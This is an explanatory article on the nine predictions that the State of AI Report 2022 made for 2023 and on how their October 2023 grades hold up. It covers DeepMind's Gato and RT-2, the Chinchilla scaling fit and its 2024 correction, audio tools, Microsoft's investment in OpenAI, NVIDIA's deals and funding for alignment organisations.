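# The State of AI Report's 2022 Predictions for 2023 and How They Were Graded

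## The nine predictions and how they were graded

The State of AI Report is a free annual slide deck on artificial intelligence (AI), with sections on research, industry, politics and safety. Two investors, Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, started it in 2018 and wrote it together until 2022. Benaich founded Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that backs AI and life science companies, and holds a doctorate in cancer research. Hogarth co-founded the concert service Songkick and later Plural, which invests in European start-ups. In an interview, Zeta Alpha's *Nathan Benaich*, Benaich recalled that both men admired Mary Meeker's yearly survey of the internet and saw no equivalent for AI. They wanted something that a researcher at OpenAI and a politician could both take seriously.

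Each edition ends with a list of predictions for the next twelve months and a review of the previous list. The fifth edition, *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022), made nine predictions. It came out on 11 October 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when image generators were the main AI news. The launch post, *Welcome to State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022), led with small labs such as Stability AI and Midjourney, which had matched the image generators of OpenAI and Google within months. It also put the number of safety researchers at large AI labs at about 300, up from under 100 a year earlier. The nine predictions ran until 12 October 2023, when Benaich published the next edition and graded them.

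### What the predictions were about

Three of the predictions concern AI models and tools. Researchers usually measure a model's size by its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Benaich and Hogarth used two 2022 models from DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory, as points of comparison. Gato had about 1.2 billion parameters and could handle text, images, games and a robot arm. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and its results persuaded many developers that they had been making models too large and training them on too little data. The prediction about Gato's successor also specifies reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by reward and penalty for its actions in an environment. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce given examples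 and receives no reward signal.

Another three predictions concern money for AI labs. GAFAM stands for Google, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Microsoft. NVIDIA designs the chips used to train most large models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across economically valuable tasks, and several start-ups had said they aimed to build it. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend.

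The remaining predictions deal with chip start-ups, regulation and training data. Benaich and Hogarth expected a politician to propose rules for AGI labs similar to biosafety levels (BSL), the four graded sets of containment rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. AI developers had been training on user-generated content, which is the text, images and other material that people post on sites such as the discussion site Reddit. Benaich and Hogarth predicted that one of these developers would agree to pay for it.

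Benaich explained some of these choices to Zeta Alpha about two months after publication. He said the authors make predictions partly to keep the report "spicy" and partly to push themselves to work out where things are heading. The biosafety idea came from his own field. A biologist who experiments on viruses must work in a specific facility, follow safety protocols and log what happens, while someone doing risky work on a computer need do none of this, and he thought some politicians would object to the difference. He also conceded that regulating a whole organisation would be crude when only part of its work is dangerous. He expected an NVIDIA deal within months, pointing to the many model developers then raising money. He doubted the chip start-ups because, after roughly five years, it was still hard to name a kind of machine learning work that their new designs had made possible. He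 said only that the prediction about big technology companies was already coming true, and he did not explain the other five.

### The grades of October 2023

*State of AI Report 2023* (Benaich, 2023) marked five of the nine predictions YES, three NO and one with a tilde (~), and gave a line of evidence for each.

| No. | Prediction, in short form | Grade | Evidence cited in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
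| 1 | DeepMind trains a multimodal RL model with 10 billion parameters, ten times Gato's size | NO | No public research of this kind |
| 2 | NVIDIA announces a strategic relationship with an AGI-focused organisation | ~ | Investments in several AI developers, including Cohere, Inflection AI and Adept, instead of one relationship |
| 3 | A leading language model trains on ten times more data than Chinchilla | YES | Reported 13 trillion tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4, against 1.4 trillion; 2 trillion for Meta's Llama 2 |
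| 4 | Generative audio tools attract over 100,000 developers by September 2023 | YES | Over 1 million users each, by their own count, for the voice generators ElevenLabs and Resemble.ai |
| 5 | A GAFAM company invests over $1 billion in an AGI or open-source AI company | YES | Microsoft's further $10 billion for OpenAI in January 2023 |
| 6 | A high-profile chip start-up shuts down or sells for less than half its latest valuation | NO | Markdowns, but no major shutdown or cut-price sale |
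| 7 | An elected UK, US or EU politician backs regulating AGI labs like biosafety labs | NO | Many more calls for regulation, but no backing for the biosafety model |
| 8 | Over $100 million goes into dedicated alignment organisations | YES | Up to $4 billion for the AI developer Anthropic in September 2023 |
| 9 | A major user-generated content site reaches a commercial settlement with an AI start-up over training data | YES | OpenAI's six-year licence for data from the image library Shutterstock |

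The accuracy page of the State of AI Report (2026) explains the grading method and now calls the three grades hit, partial and miss. The authors grade their own predictions a year later and print a one-line justification so that readers can dispute a grade. A partial means that the prediction was right in direction but missed one of its own terms. For example, the event may have happened on a different scale or through a different company from the one named, or a figure may have come close to the threshold without reaching it. The publisher concedes that grading takes judgement and advises readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion".

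The same suspicion could extend to full hits. The publisher says every prediction has a named event, a threshold and a deadline, but parts of the 2022 list are looser. Words such as "strategic", "high profile", "major" and "dedicated" have no agreed test, so whoever grades the list has to decide what they cover. Benaich's page for the 2023 edition gives a sensible standard for such cases, which is to avoid "rounding a nearby event into a complete success". Whether all five hits meet that standard depends on the exact wording of each prediction.

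The publisher also says that it never edits a prediction after publication, but it reworded two of the nine in the 2023 scorecard, though neither change could have affected a grade. "An order of magnitude larger" became "10x larger", and the alignment prediction's "as more people become aware" became "as we become aware".

### The hit rate

Five of the nine predictions on the 2022 list were full hits, a strict hit rate of 56%. Half credit for the NVIDIA prediction, which was graded a partial hit, raises the rate to 61%. Across all eight lists from 2018 to 2025, the State of AI Report has graded 69 predictions as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, or 48% strict and 57% with half credit for partials. The 2022 list did slightly better than the series as a whole, but changing one verdict on a list of nine would move the strict rate by eleven percentage points, more than the eight-point gap between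 the two strict rates.

An earlier version of the State of AI Report's online scorecard, covering 59 graded predictions, gave a success rate of 66% "with partial credit". That figure counts all eight partially correct predictions as full hits (39/59). Counting each as half a hit would give 59%.

The publisher has also broken down its record by topic for the lists from 2018 to 2024. With half credit included, its predictions scored 75% on industry, 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% each on investment and geopolitics. It concludes that it predicts technologists better than it predicts dealmakers and governments. The 2022 list does not follow that pattern very closely. Five of its nine predictions depended on a business deal or a company's failure (numbers 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9), and Benaich graded three of those as hits.

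### What the format cannot show

Benaich and Hogarth attached no probabilities to their predictions, so readers can't tell which ones they considered near-certain and which they considered long shots. Readers also can't test their calibration, which would require checking whether events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time, and likewise at other levels of confidence.

A hit rate means little without some idea of how likely each event was. If the nine events had been independent and each had a 20% chance, a forecaster would expect about two hits and would get five or more only about 2% of the time, so five hits (56%) would be an outstanding result. If each had an 80% chance, the forecaster would expect about seven hits, and five would be a poor result. The events were not in fact independent, because several depended on how much money would flow into AI companies, and the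 boom that followed ChatGPT pushed those in the same direction.

The publisher answers part of this on its accuracy page, arguing that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark because most of its predictions are "low base-rate events", such as the collapse of a particular acquisition or the crossing of a particular dollar threshold within a year. Someone who predicted that nothing unusual would happen would score well without informing readers. The objection to coin flips is fair, but the publisher does not estimate the base rates, so readers still cannot tell how far above chance its record is.

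An outside estimate exists for an earlier list. In Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), 31 users of the forecasting website gave a median answer of about 4 out of eight, with the middle half of the forecast running from 3.0 to 4.95. Five were judged true, about one more than the median forecast. A median of 4 means that the forecasters thought the average prediction about as likely as not, which is hard to reconcile with a list made up mostly of unlikely events. However, the question stayed open until the end of December 2020, so forecasters could use up to three months of news that the authors did not have. They were also forecasting how the authors would grade themselves, which could differ from what actually happened.

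A follow-up, Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2021 predictions will be judged true* (2021), drew 30 forecasters. Benaich and Hogarth later marked four of the eight predictions on that list correct. Metaculus does not appear to have hosted a question on the 2022 list, so there is no comparable estimate of how hard those nine predictions were.

A hit rate also leaves out developments the authors failed to foresee. Benaich told Zeta Alpha that they had not predicted a model like ChatGPT, the most consequential AI product of the period, but this omission does not lower their score.

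### Late events

In the 2022 edition, Benaich and Hogarth added a bonus slide, headed "better late than never", to check whether six predictions from 2018, 2019 and 2020 had come true late. They marked five "Yes" and one "Sort of". One of the five, from 2018, was that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They had graded it a miss in 2019, but by 2022 the United States had passed a law that barred recipients of its chip subsidies from expanding in China.

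The current scorecard gives no such credit. The State of AI Report still counts the 2018 chip prediction as a miss because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". Metaculus settled its question about the 2020 list at 5, based on the 2021 grades, and the scorecard still shows five hits for that list, so the bonus slide did not raise the total. However, the scorecard counts the 2020 prediction that NVIDIA would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm as a hit, citing the end of the deal in February 2022, sixteen months after the prediction.

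Under the rule, nothing that happened after 12 October 2023 can turn the 2022 list's three misses into hits. A hit also stays a hit if the deal behind it later fails.

### Who graded

Benaich and Hogarth wrote the predictions together, but Hogarth had left by the time they were graded. Benaich writes in *Full Reference for LLMs* that he has been the sole author since 2023 and that a team from Air Street Capital produces the report. Hogarth was by then running the UK government's AI safety taskforce, as Perrigo (2023) noted in the TIME article *How the AI Landscape Has Shifted Over the Past Year*. Perrigo also reported that five of the nine predictions had "turned out to be accurate", but did not mention that this was the verdict of one of the people who had made them.

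In the 2022 edition, Benaich and Hogarth both declared investments or advisory roles, held personally or through funds, in companies whose work they cited. Benaich referred readers to Air Street's portfolio and repeated the declaration in 2023. Hogarth named Anthropic and Helsing, a German defence start-up. Anthropic's fundraising later earned the alignment prediction its YES. On the bonus slide, Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation supported a belated "Yes" on AI companies changing how they govern themselves, and a $100 million funding round at Helsing supported another on defence start-ups. Neither man disclosed the size of his stakes.

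## Predictions about models: a larger Gato, more training data and audio tools

The prediction of a larger Gato was graded a miss, and that grade depends on how strictly one reads "RL". The predictions about training data and audio tools were graded hits. The training data grade depends on how strictly one reads "10x", and the audio tools grade depends on who counts as a developer.

### A DeepMind model ten times the size of Gato

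Benaich and Hogarth predicted that DeepMind would train a "10B parameter multimodal RL model", an order of magnitude larger than Gato. A multimodal model can handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. Gato had 1.2 billion parameters, so the predicted model would actually be a little over eight times as large.

Gato is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. Such a network takes in a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, got it to handle pictures and actions as well by turning every kind of data into one sequence:

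- They split text into words and word pieces and gave each a number from 0 to 31,999.
- They cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, ordered row by row. A small network turns each square into a list of numbers that fills one place in the sequence.
- They gave button presses in video games numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- They squeezed continuous quantities, such as the force on a robot's joint, into the range from −1 to 1, divided that range into 1,024 equal bins, and numbered the bins from 32,000 to 33,023.

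At each moment in a game or robot task, the tokens for what the agent observes come first, then a separator, then the tokens for what it does. To run Gato on a task, the researchers start the sequence with a demonstration and add the current observation. Gato produces an action one token at a time, software converts the tokens into a button press or motor command, and the next observation goes at the end of the sequence.

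Gato learned to predict each token from those before it, and its training loss counted only errors on text and actions. For the simulated tasks, Reed and colleagues recorded specialist agents trained with RL and kept the episodes that earned at least 80% of an expert's reward. Gato therefore learned to imitate RL agents without receiving any reward itself. The researchers say they trained it "in a purely supervised manner" for simplicity, and that RL would also have worked in principle. Gato reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of 604 tasks.

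It was natural to expect a bigger Gato. Reed and colleagues compared versions with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, and the larger ones did better after the same amount of training. They had kept Gato small only so that it could control a robot in real time.

Benaich and Hogarth knew that Gato was not an RL model. Their 2022 edition describes its training as "fully supervised" and notes, beside a 2021 prediction about RL agents, that it "is not trained with RL". They still marked that prediction a hit, citing Gato as progress in the right direction along with a second model that did use RL.

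The obvious candidate for a larger Gato was *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in July 2023, inside the prediction window. It came from Google DeepMind, which Google had formed that April by merging DeepMind with its Google Brain laboratory. *RT-2* started from existing models that could answer questions about images, with 5, 12 and 55 billion parameters, and trained them further on web data and robot demonstrations collected by 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. Like Gato, RT-2 represents actions as tokens. It controls a robot by writing eight whole numbers: one signals that the task is over, six move and turn the hand, and one sets the gripper.

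RT-2 did about as well on familiar tasks as RT-1, an earlier model with 35 million parameters, and about twice as well with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. A version that wrote out a plan before acting could identify a rock as an improvised hammer. Gato had to be small to run fast enough to control a robot. Brohan and colleagues avoided this limit by running RT-2 in a data centre and sending commands to the robot over a network. The largest version sent one to three commands a second.

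RT-2 easily meets the prediction's size requirement. Its 12-billion-parameter version is exactly ten times as large as Gato, and its largest version is about 46 times as large. It does not meet the requirement on training method, because Brohan and colleagues trained it to predict the next token in recorded demonstrations. This method, which roboticists call behaviour cloning, is supervised training, as Gato's was.

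The grade of miss is correct if "RL model" means a model trained by RL, but RT-2 has a good claim to be a hit if the term means a model like Gato. The comparison with Gato favours the looser reading, since it would be odd to measure an RL model against one that did not use RL. But the authors knew the difference and still wrote "RL". RT-2 is also narrower than Gato, which played dozens of video games as well as moving a robot arm.

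The evidence for a miss is weaker than the grade suggests. Benaich wrote that there had been no public research "along these lines", and the State of AI Report still gives that reason on its current scorecard. Yet RT-2 has its own slide in Benaich's 2023 edition. RT-2 met the prediction's terms on developer, size, multimodality and date, but not on training method. That is a partial by the publisher's definition, which looks like the fairest grade.

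More than a year after the prediction's deadline, researchers outside DeepMind built something closer to what it literally described. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) introduced GEA, a single agent for handling objects, navigation, video games and operating software. Its developers found that supervised training alone produced a capable agent that rarely recovered from its mistakes, so they added RL in live environments. *OmniActor* (2025) also describes combining the two methods.

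### Ten times Chinchilla's training data

This prediction said that a model would be trained on ten times more data and that it would prove "data-set scaling vs. parameter scaling". Benaich's evidence addresses only the increase in data.

The contrast between data and parameters comes from the Chinchilla experiment. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) studied how a developer with a fixed amount of computation should divide it between a larger model and more text. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the computation. The researchers trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best division in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which did best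 at each amount of computation. They also set nine fixed amounts of computation and looked for the best model size at each, and they fitted a formula to all the results.

By all three methods, parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the computing budget, a developer should make the model about three times larger and train it on about three times more text. Earlier OpenAI research had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the model and normally falls during training. The earlier researchers had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than necessary and so understated how well models could perform with less data.

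DeepMind trained Chinchilla to test whether a smaller model trained on more text would perform better for the same computing budget. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher.

The fitted formula makes the trade-off concrete:

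L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the loss, the average penalty for the model's predictions of the next token, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 estimates the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows.

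For Chinchilla, the second term is 0.083 and the third is 0.163, which gives a loss of about 1.94, roughly the same as guessing evenly among seven tokens. Ten times the data cuts the third term to 0.086 and the loss to 1.86. Ten times the parameters cuts the second term to 0.038 and the loss to 1.89. Either change multiplies the training compute by ten, so adding data looks like the better use of it, as Benaich and Hogarth expected.

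That advantage depends on a faulty fit, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the results of about 240 training runs from the dots on a published chart and fitted the formula again. They work at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They found that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, enough to shift the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The original fitting procedure had also stopped before it reached the best values, which the Chinchilla researchers confirmed. The new version is:

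L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table applies both formulas to the same choices. The losses are comparable within a column but not between columns, because the two fits assume different minimum losses.

| Change from Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss, original 2022 fit | Loss, Epoch AI's 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 10 times the tokens | 1.859 | 1.931 |
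| 10 times the parameters | 1.891 | 1.929 |
| About 3.2 times as much of each | 1.865 | 1.921 |

On the corrected fit, data and parameters matter almost equally, and splitting a budget between them works better than spending it all on either. The main Chinchilla finding therefore still holds, and the correction strengthens it. The original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which contradicted both the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues had used and the results of their other two methods. Besiroglu and colleagues get about 20 from the corrected formula.

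Neither model cited as evidence for the hit reaches the threshold of 14 trillion tokens, ten times Chinchilla's data. OpenAI did not disclose how much data it used for GPT-4, so Benaich relied on leaks that put the figure at about 13 trillion, and wrote "We don't know for sure" on the scorecard. Elsewhere in the same edition, he calculated that this was 9.3 times Chinchilla's total. Meta's Llama 2, his other example, reached only 1.4 times that total. A reader might forgive GPT-4's small shortfall because the figure is only approximate, but under the publisher's definition, a near miss on a number is a partial.

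A token count can also include repeated text, because developers sometimes train a model on the same text more than once. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on its Wikipedia text 3.4 times and on its main collection of web pages 1.24 times. By their figures, the 1.4 trillion tokens contained about 1.27 trillion distinct ones. The term "data points" in the prediction could mean total or distinct tokens. If GPT-4 had been trained on all of its text twice, its 13 trillion tokens would include 6.5 trillion distinct ones, only about five times Chinchilla's distinct total.

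The second half of the prediction is harder to defend. One model isn't enough to show that data matters more than parameters, because that requires a comparison in which one increases at the expense of the other. A developer who followed the Chinchilla rule and trained on 14 trillion tokens would want a model of about 660 billion parameters, so both would have grown almost tenfold.

GPT-4's parameter count may have grown even more than its training data. Benaich repeated the rumour he considered most plausible, from the programmer and entrepreneur George Hotz, that GPT-4 combined eight sets of weights with 220 billion parameters each. That would total 1.76 trillion parameters, 25 times Chinchilla's count. Models of this design use only some of their parameters for any given token, so the counts are only roughly comparable, but they hardly support scaling data over parameters. The best evidence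 for data scaling was DeepMind's comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher, published about half a year before the prediction.

Meta openly passed the threshold in April 2024, six months after the window closed, when it released Llama 3 and reported training it on more than 15 trillion tokens. The larger of the two models released that month had 70 billion parameters, the same as Chinchilla, so it was trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers exceed the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter because the rule minimizes loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model with extra training is cheaper to use. Benaich and Hogarth were right that training sets would grow enormously, but their prediction did not mention running costs, which were part of the reason.

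Judged by its wording, the data prediction deserves a partial grade. The direction was right and the reported figure was close to the predicted ten times, though below it. But the figure comes from a leak and cannot support the prediction's claim about proof.

### Audio tools with over 100,000 developers

Benaich supported this hit with the numbers of users that ElevenLabs and Resemble.ai claimed, over a million each, although the prediction was about developers.

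A developer, in the usual sense, writes software that calls on the voice generator, while a user can be anyone who types a sentence into a website and downloads the recording. Benaich and Hogarth used "developer" in that sense elsewhere in the 2022 edition, where "developer tools" are products that help programmers write code. Benaich did not say how many developers either company had.

Each tool's million users could still include enough developers. If one in ten users of either tool were a developer, that tool alone would reach 100,000. If the prediction counts developers across both tools, one in twenty would be enough, provided that few people used both. Both shares are plausible for a new technology that programmers were keen to try, but neither can be assumed, because the products also appeal to video makers and hobbyists.

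The user counts came from the companies, and a total "since launch" includes people who tried the tool once and never returned. Benaich also gave no date for the counts, although the prediction had a September deadline and he graded it in October. Given the tenfold margin, these weaknesses wouldn't matter much if the companies had counted developers rather than users.

The prediction was right that audio tools would quickly find a large audience. Its claim about developers remains unproven, and grading it as correct requires counting users in place of developers.

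## Predictions about money for AI labs: Microsoft and OpenAI, NVIDIA, and alignment funding

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is the clearest hit on the 2022 list because it fulfills the prediction as written. The NVIDIA and alignment predictions are harder to grade. Benaich seems to have been too strict about NVIDIA and too lenient about alignment.

### Microsoft's investment in OpenAI

The State of AI Report 2022 predicted that a GAFAM company would invest more than $1 billion in "an AGI or open source AI company", and gave OpenAI as the example. On 23 January 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" in OpenAI, its third after 2019 and 2021. Microsoft would build more supercomputers for OpenAI's research, use OpenAI's models across its own products and remain OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Neither Microsoft's announcement nor OpenAI's statement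 that day (OpenAI, 2023) gave the sum.

The $10 billion figure on Benaich's scorecard came from press reports. Two weeks before the announcement, Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft was discussing an investment of as much as $10 billion over several years. In a second article the same day, Fortune (2023) cautioned that the figure might include the value of services as well as cash. This was plausible because computing was one of OpenAI's largest needs and Microsoft sells it.

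Microsoft confirmed the scale of its investment in its filing for the quarter to September 2024, which disclosed "total funding commitments of $13 billion" to OpenAI, as GeekWire reported. It had committed $1 billion in 2019 and up to $2 billion in 2021, which leaves about $10 billion for 2023. Later filings show how much Microsoft had paid. The newsletter Deep Quarry reported the figure for September 2025, and Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 gives the latest one (Microsoft, 2026).

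| Date | Total committed to OpenAI | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | Not disclosed |
| March 2021 | Up to $3 billion | Not disclosed |
| January 2023 | About $13 billion | Not disclosed |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $11.6 billion |
| June 2026 | $13 billion | $11.9 billion |

Benaich wrote that Microsoft "invested a further $10B" in January 2023, but Microsoft only promised the money that month. It still had $1.1 billion to pay almost three and a half years later. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) also counts promised money as invested when it puts the total through early 2023 at about $13 billion. Microsoft has not disclosed how much it had paid by the end of the prediction window. The grade is still sound, because most readers would call an announced commitment of several billion dollars an investment of over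 $1 billion.

The State of AI Report's full scorecard still puts the deal at $10 billion, while *The Calls We Got Right*, its page about its best predictions, uses Microsoft's own phrase and gives no figure. The second description is safer and supports grading the prediction as correct just as well.

### How hard the OpenAI call was

Anyone following the industry in October 2022 could have seen that this deal was possible. In the same edition as the prediction, Benaich and Hogarth discussed large technology companies supplying AI labs with computing power. They singled out Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI and added "We expect more to come." That investment, made in 2019, was exactly $1 billion, so it would not have met a threshold of more than $1 billion. The larger 2021 deal was a better precedent, but Microsoft did not disclose it until January 2023.

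Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI as early as April 2022, according to testimony that GeekWire covered in May 2026. The testimony came from a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk against the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in an internal email in April 2022 that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. He was referring to the early personal computer business, in which IBM made the machines but Microsoft, which supplied the software, became the more valuable company.

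An earlier GeekWire article, based on more than 200 documents from the case, dates the start of negotiations to summer 2022. The two dates are compatible, since Microsoft could have planned the investment before it began to negotiate. According to the documents, Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the most-cited goal inside the company that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's leaders wanted OpenAI to reach that goal before they would justify investing as much as $10 billion more.

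The Information and the Wall Street Journal made the talks public on 20 October 2022, nine days after the prediction. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) summarised those reports, which did not give an amount. Benaich therefore took little risk when he told an interviewer in December that this prediction was already coming true.

The deal was already well under way when Benaich and Hogarth made their prediction, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Documents sent to investors had set the end of 2022 as the target for closing. ChatGPT's success made the investment look better, but the prediction's success depended less on the boom that followed than the deal's January date suggests. No public evidence indicates that Benaich or Hogarth knew about the talks. Their prediction was reasonable based on public information but had a real chance of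 failing, though anyone inside either company would have thought the deal very likely.

The prediction could also be met in several ways, because it covered an investment by any of five companies in any AGI or open-source AI company. A second deal met it on 25 September 2023, when Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Amazon invested $1.25 billion immediately, through a note that it could convert into shares, and the other $2.75 billion in March 2024. The first payment alone passed the threshold more than two weeks before the deadline. Anthropic fits the description of an AGI company, since Benaich and Hogarth had predicted in 2021 that it would become a "third pole of AGI research".

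Amazon doubled its commitment to Anthropic to $8 billion in November 2024. Google had bought a stake in the company for about $300 million by early 2023, and agreed to invest up to $2 billion more about two weeks after Benaich published his grades. Microsoft committed up to $5 billion in November 2025 and booked a $3.2 billion gain on the investment in the quarter to June 2026, according to the technology reporter Julie Bort.

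### What Microsoft's stake became

Microsoft owned about 25% of OpenAI in June 2026, counting all convertible holdings as shares. Its stake had been 32.5% before funding rounds diluted it, and was 27% in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. That restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. OpenAI also committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The exclusivity that Microsoft announced in 2023 has since ended, and OpenAI can now offer all its products through any cloud provider.

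Microsoft records a share of OpenAI's profits and losses in its accounts. It booked net losses of $1.5 billion on the investment in the 2024 financial year and $4.8 billion in 2025, then a net gain of $6.5 billion in 2026. Most of that gain came from the restructuring, which reduced Microsoft's percentage but increased the value of its stake on paper. Over the three years, Microsoft's net gain was only about $0.2 billion.

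Sales to OpenAI have mattered much more. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about 7% of its total revenue. This includes OpenAI's payments under a revenue-sharing agreement. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that Microsoft recorded another $10 billion from OpenAI in the following quarter, about 11% of that quarter's total. Microsoft's profit from these sales is smaller, because it has to build and run the data centres that earn the revenue. In 2019, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote to colleagues that the real money would come from cloud revenue if OpenAI succeeded.

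A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a $92 billion return on the company's cumulative $13 billion investment in OpenAI. Nadella confirmed the figures in court and said the return could just as easily have been zero.

### NVIDIA's relationships with AI developers

Benaich and Hogarth predicted that NVIDIA would announce "a strategic relationship with an AGI focused organisation". Benaich graded this as partially correct because NVIDIA had invested in many such organisations, including Cohere, Inflection AI and Adept, rather than forming a relationship with just one.

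The Inflection deal comes closest to what the prediction described. Inflection, a start-up run by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, made a conversational assistant called Pi. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion in a round led by Microsoft, NVIDIA and the technology billionaires Reid Hoffman, Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt. At the same time, it announced that it was working with NVIDIA and the cloud company CoreWeave on a cluster of 22,000 H100s, then NVIDIA's most powerful AI chip. About 3,500 of the chips were already working and had just completed a standard test based on training GPT-3, which took them about 11 minutes.

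The deal gave NVIDIA a stake in Inflection, which needed a very large number of NVIDIA's chips. At roughly $30,000 each, 22,000 H100s would have cost about $660 million, or half of what Inflection had raised. Microsoft similarly held a stake in OpenAI and supplied it with computing power, and Benaich and Hogarth had used that relationship as their main example of a computing partnership.

NVIDIA's relationship with Inflection was arguably not strategic. NVIDIA co-led the round with four other investors, CoreWeave ran the cluster, and NVIDIA sold the same chips to Inflection's competitors. NVIDIA had a smaller role in funding Adept and Cohere, joining a $350 million round at Adept in March 2023 and a $270 million round at Cohere in June without leading either. Someone who took "strategic" to mean an exclusive or unusually deep alliance could reasonably conclude that NVIDIA had formed none.

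Benaich gave a different reason, the number of deals, but that should not have lowered the grade. The prediction that NVIDIA would form a relationship with an organisation was not limited to one, so further relationships could not make it less true. At least one of the organisations, Adept, also fit the description, because the 2022 edition had called it "focused on AGI". The prediction was a hit if the Inflection deal was strategic, and a miss if none of the deals was, or perhaps a partial for getting the direction right.

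On balance, a hit seems a fairer grade than a partial, because the Inflection deal combined ownership with a joint computing project and both were public. A partial would also require the deal to have missed some term of the prediction, and it is hard to name one.

Two of the three companies did not last long as independent contenders. Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, and Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and much of its team three months later. NVIDIA later made much larger deals. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems. The companies did not complete the deal in that form, and in February 2026 NVIDIA instead agreed to put $30 billion into an OpenAI funding round. In November 2025 NVIDIA had also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in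 Anthropic, alongside $5 billion from Microsoft, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud capacity running on NVIDIA chips. Either relationship would easily satisfy the wording of the 2022 prediction, but both came years too late to count.

### Over $100 million for alignment organisations

The 2022 report predicted that investors would put more than $100 million into "dedicated AI Alignment organisations" within a year. Benaich graded this a hit because Anthropic, which he called "an AI research and safety company", had raised up to $4 billion from Amazon in September 2023.

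The State of AI Report's full scorecard still cites the Amazon deal, but its page about its best predictions now cites the $450 million that Anthropic raised in May 2023, without explaining the change. The May round is better evidence in some respects, because it was a completed sale of shares rather than a commitment of up to a maximum amount, and Anthropic said the money would support safety research as well as its products. Amazon's investment looks more like an ordinary commercial alliance, because it came with an agreement that made Amazon Anthropic's main cloud provider. Both amounts are far above $100 million, so the grade depends on whether Anthropic was a dedicated alignment organisation.

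The 2022 edition supports both answers. In a chart comparing funding for AI safety and AI capabilities, Benaich and Hogarth counted Anthropic's fundraising as safety money and that of Adept, Cohere, Inflection and three other developers as capabilities money. This classification appeared in the same edition as the prediction, so Benaich did not invent it later to grade the prediction as correct.

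A few slides later, though, the State of AI Report calls Conjecture "the first well funded startup purely focusing on AGI alignment". Conjecture, a London company led by Connor Leahy, had raised millions of dollars from investors including the founders of GitHub, Stripe and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Anthropic had by then raised hundreds of millions, so Conjecture could be the first only if Anthropic was not purely focused on alignment. The same slide gives Anthropic as an example of "new AGI focused labs taking alignment research more seriously", a weaker description than "dedicated".

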